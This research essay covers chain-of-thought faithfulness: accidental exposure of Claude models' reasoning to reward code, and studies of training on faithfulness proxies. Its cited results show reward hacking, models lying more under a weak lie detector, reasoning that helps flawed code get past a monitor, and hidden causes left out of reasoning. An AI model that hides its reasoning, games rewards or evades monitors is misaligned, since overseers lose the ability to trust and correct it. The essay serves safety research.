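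Anthropic writes in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and maths environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. For the earlier Claude Opus 4, the exposure seems to have resulted from unclear priorities about whether to avoid it.

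The exposure matters because many held-out measures depend on reading the reasoning. If the reward also depended on how that reasoning looked, a clean transcript is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. Anthropic says it doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. It still considers the risk low that the model learned to game its alignment evaluations. One reason it is not more concerned is that it never relied heavily on this evidence. It has "little confidence" that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons.

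When Anthropic replaced a model's reasoning text with a paraphrase, the model did no worse on maths problems, which suggests that the wording didn't carry hidden information on those problems. But a paraphrase test can't reveal a cause of the model's answer that the reasoning leaves out.

The larger error should have been easy to find. Inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would have had a more than 99.9% chance of revealing at least one chain of thought exposed by that error, compared with under 1% for the smaller error. Redwood Research suggests automatically changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes, which could cover far more cases. It estimates, though it admits this is speculative, that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that a process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

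Redwood Research doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models seem to write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, so training on the output also shapes the reasoning. If so, hiding the reasoning from the reward code is necessary but not enough to protect it. Redwood Research also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. But Yan and Hewitt cite a May 2026 OpenAI report on accidental grading of reasoning, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to one company.

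Anthropic's procedure for fixing problems shows how developers can act on a held-out measure without training on it. When monitoring or an audit finds a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use that evaluation to compare possible fixes. They take the training data for the fix from a third source and don't use the original monitoring to develop the fix. Some information from the monitoring or audit still reaches the training process, because staff use the findings to decide what to try to fix.

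### The case for training on a metric

Leaving faithfulness out of the objective doesn't keep reasoning faithful. Models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers, and rewarding only correct answers reduces this problem up to a point, after which progress plateaus. Other rewards can make reasoning less faithful. When Yan and Hewitt rewarded models for exceeding a word limit stated in the prompt, regardless of their reasoning, the models wrote up to three times the limit while reasoning mainly about staying within it. A developer who doesn't train on faithfulness keeps the metric as a clean measure, but may only use it to confirm that the reasoning is unfaithful.

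Hase and Potts found that some gains also extend to cues outside the training data, as did Turpin and colleagues. This is evidence against the crudest kind of gaming, though the new cues were fairly similar to the old ones.

The forum essay adds that strong and varied proxies may be safe to train on. In an experiment it describes, researchers at FAR.AI used a lie detector based on a model's activations to help choose what to reward. Under reinforcement learning, the models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. Keeping the model close to its honest starting point, or using DPO, also led to honesty. In an Anthropic experiment, a model trained to get flawed code past monitors could use its reasoning to help it evade either of two monitors alone, but not both together.

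Those results are hard to apply to faithfulness metrics because Zaman and Srivastava found none that reliably beat chance. Combining several corruption tests also wouldn't remove the blind spot they share. The argument from strong proxies therefore supports training on planted causes more than training on corruption tests.

How developers use a metric also matters. The forum essay suggests that when a judge detects bad behaviour, developers could write down the general principle the behaviour violates and train the model on examples that follow it. This seems less likely to teach concealment than penalising each detected case. The rewriting step in Hase and Potts's method is similar because it also gives the model an example to learn from.

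### Giving the reward model evidence of the cause

Developers can also try to make reasoning more faithful without rewarding a faithfulness score. Jia and colleagues did so by changing the training update. Ferreira and colleagues instead changed the reward model's input. For each response, they removed the forbidden information from the prompt and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that it had used the forbidden information, then had the reward model score it.

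They tried two rules. One added the sentence whenever the two answers differed. The other added it only when the forbidden information favoured the first answer but not the second. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 10 responses per question. The table shows the share of responses they counted as unfaithful, meaning the forbidden information produced the answer and the reasoning didn't acknowledge it. These results use the larger of their two reward models, and "majority" means the most common answer among 16 samples.

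| Training | Maths, single answer | Maths, majority | Pronouns, single answer | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Sentence added if answers differ | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Sentence added only if the first answer was the favoured one | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

The method worked well on pronouns but helped little on maths, where the majority results remained worse than with no training. This may be because the reward model scored correct answers above incorrect ones even when the response disclosed that the book had been used, so using the book could still increase the reward.

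The method avoids one weakness of rewarding text. A model can't remove the added sentence by wording its reasoning differently, because the sentence depends on whether its answer changes. But the sentence appears whether or not the model has already admitted to using the information. The reward therefore discourages using the information and removes much of the advantage of hiding that use, without directly rewarding the model for admitting it. Some of the improvement on pronouns comes from models relying less on stereotypes, since the difference between their answers with and without the profession shrank by about 7 to 8 percentage points. That is a good result, but it seems to reduce what the models need to disclose more than it improves their explanations.

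The proxy is now based on testing particular causes instead of scoring the text. Developers must know which information to remove and be able to remove it cleanly, and they can still miss any cause they don't test. Ferreira and colleagues used the same comparison of answers to train the models and to count unfaithful responses, so a different check is needed to confirm the gain.

### Training a model to describe its reward

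Yan and Hewitt's method, reward description training, doesn't require developers to know in advance what is wrong with the reward. It has four steps:

1. They train a model on the possibly flawed reward and save its responses and their scores as training proceeds.
2. They show another language model the responses to the five questions where scores varied most. It proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
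3. They put each description in an untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. They train again from the original model. Half of the responses come from prompts that include the description, but the model learns to produce them without it, so that it states the description in its own reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt measure success with a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often a monitor catches responses that exploit the reward with how rarely it raises false alarms. For gpt-oss-20b on the word-limit task, they report that the score rose from 0.31 to 0.91, while the model exceeded the limit in every response under both methods. A model given the correct reward in ordinary training never exceeded the limit, so the flawed reward caused essentially all the violations. A change in the share of responses that exploited the reward therefore can't explain the higher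 score.

That is their best result. Across three models and three tasks, the average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. For gpt-oss-120b on the word-limit task, the score fell from 0.23 to 0.17, partly because the model exploited the reward in only 45% of responses, down from 100%. On average, the monitor caught 85% of exploiting responses, up from 18%, but it also raised more false alarms about models trained on correct rewards. The average rate of exploitation fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mostly makes exploitation easier to detect and does little to reduce it.

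The reward still depends only on the output, so this training doesn't select for the monitor's score, and the score remains useful as evidence. The description is now the proxy, and it can be wrong. In one case, gpt-oss-20b was trained on a correct coding reward that required solutions to pass all ten tests. The chosen description wrongly described this reward as favouring familiar-looking solutions and possibly rejecting valid but unconventional ones. A model that learned to repeat this description would give a false account of its training.

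A model's description of its aim may be true without causing its output. Yan and Hewitt inserted reasoning from the trained models into untrained ones and measured how often the untrained models exploited the reward. On coding, reasoning from description training raised that rate by 28 percentage points compared with reasoning from ordinary training, so the stated aim probably had some influence. On the word-limit task, reasoning from gpt-oss-20b, the model with the most impressive monitoring score, led to overlong answers 96% of the time when it stated the aim. The model's reasoning from ordinary training, which often listed many topics to cover, led to them 92% of the time without stating the aim.
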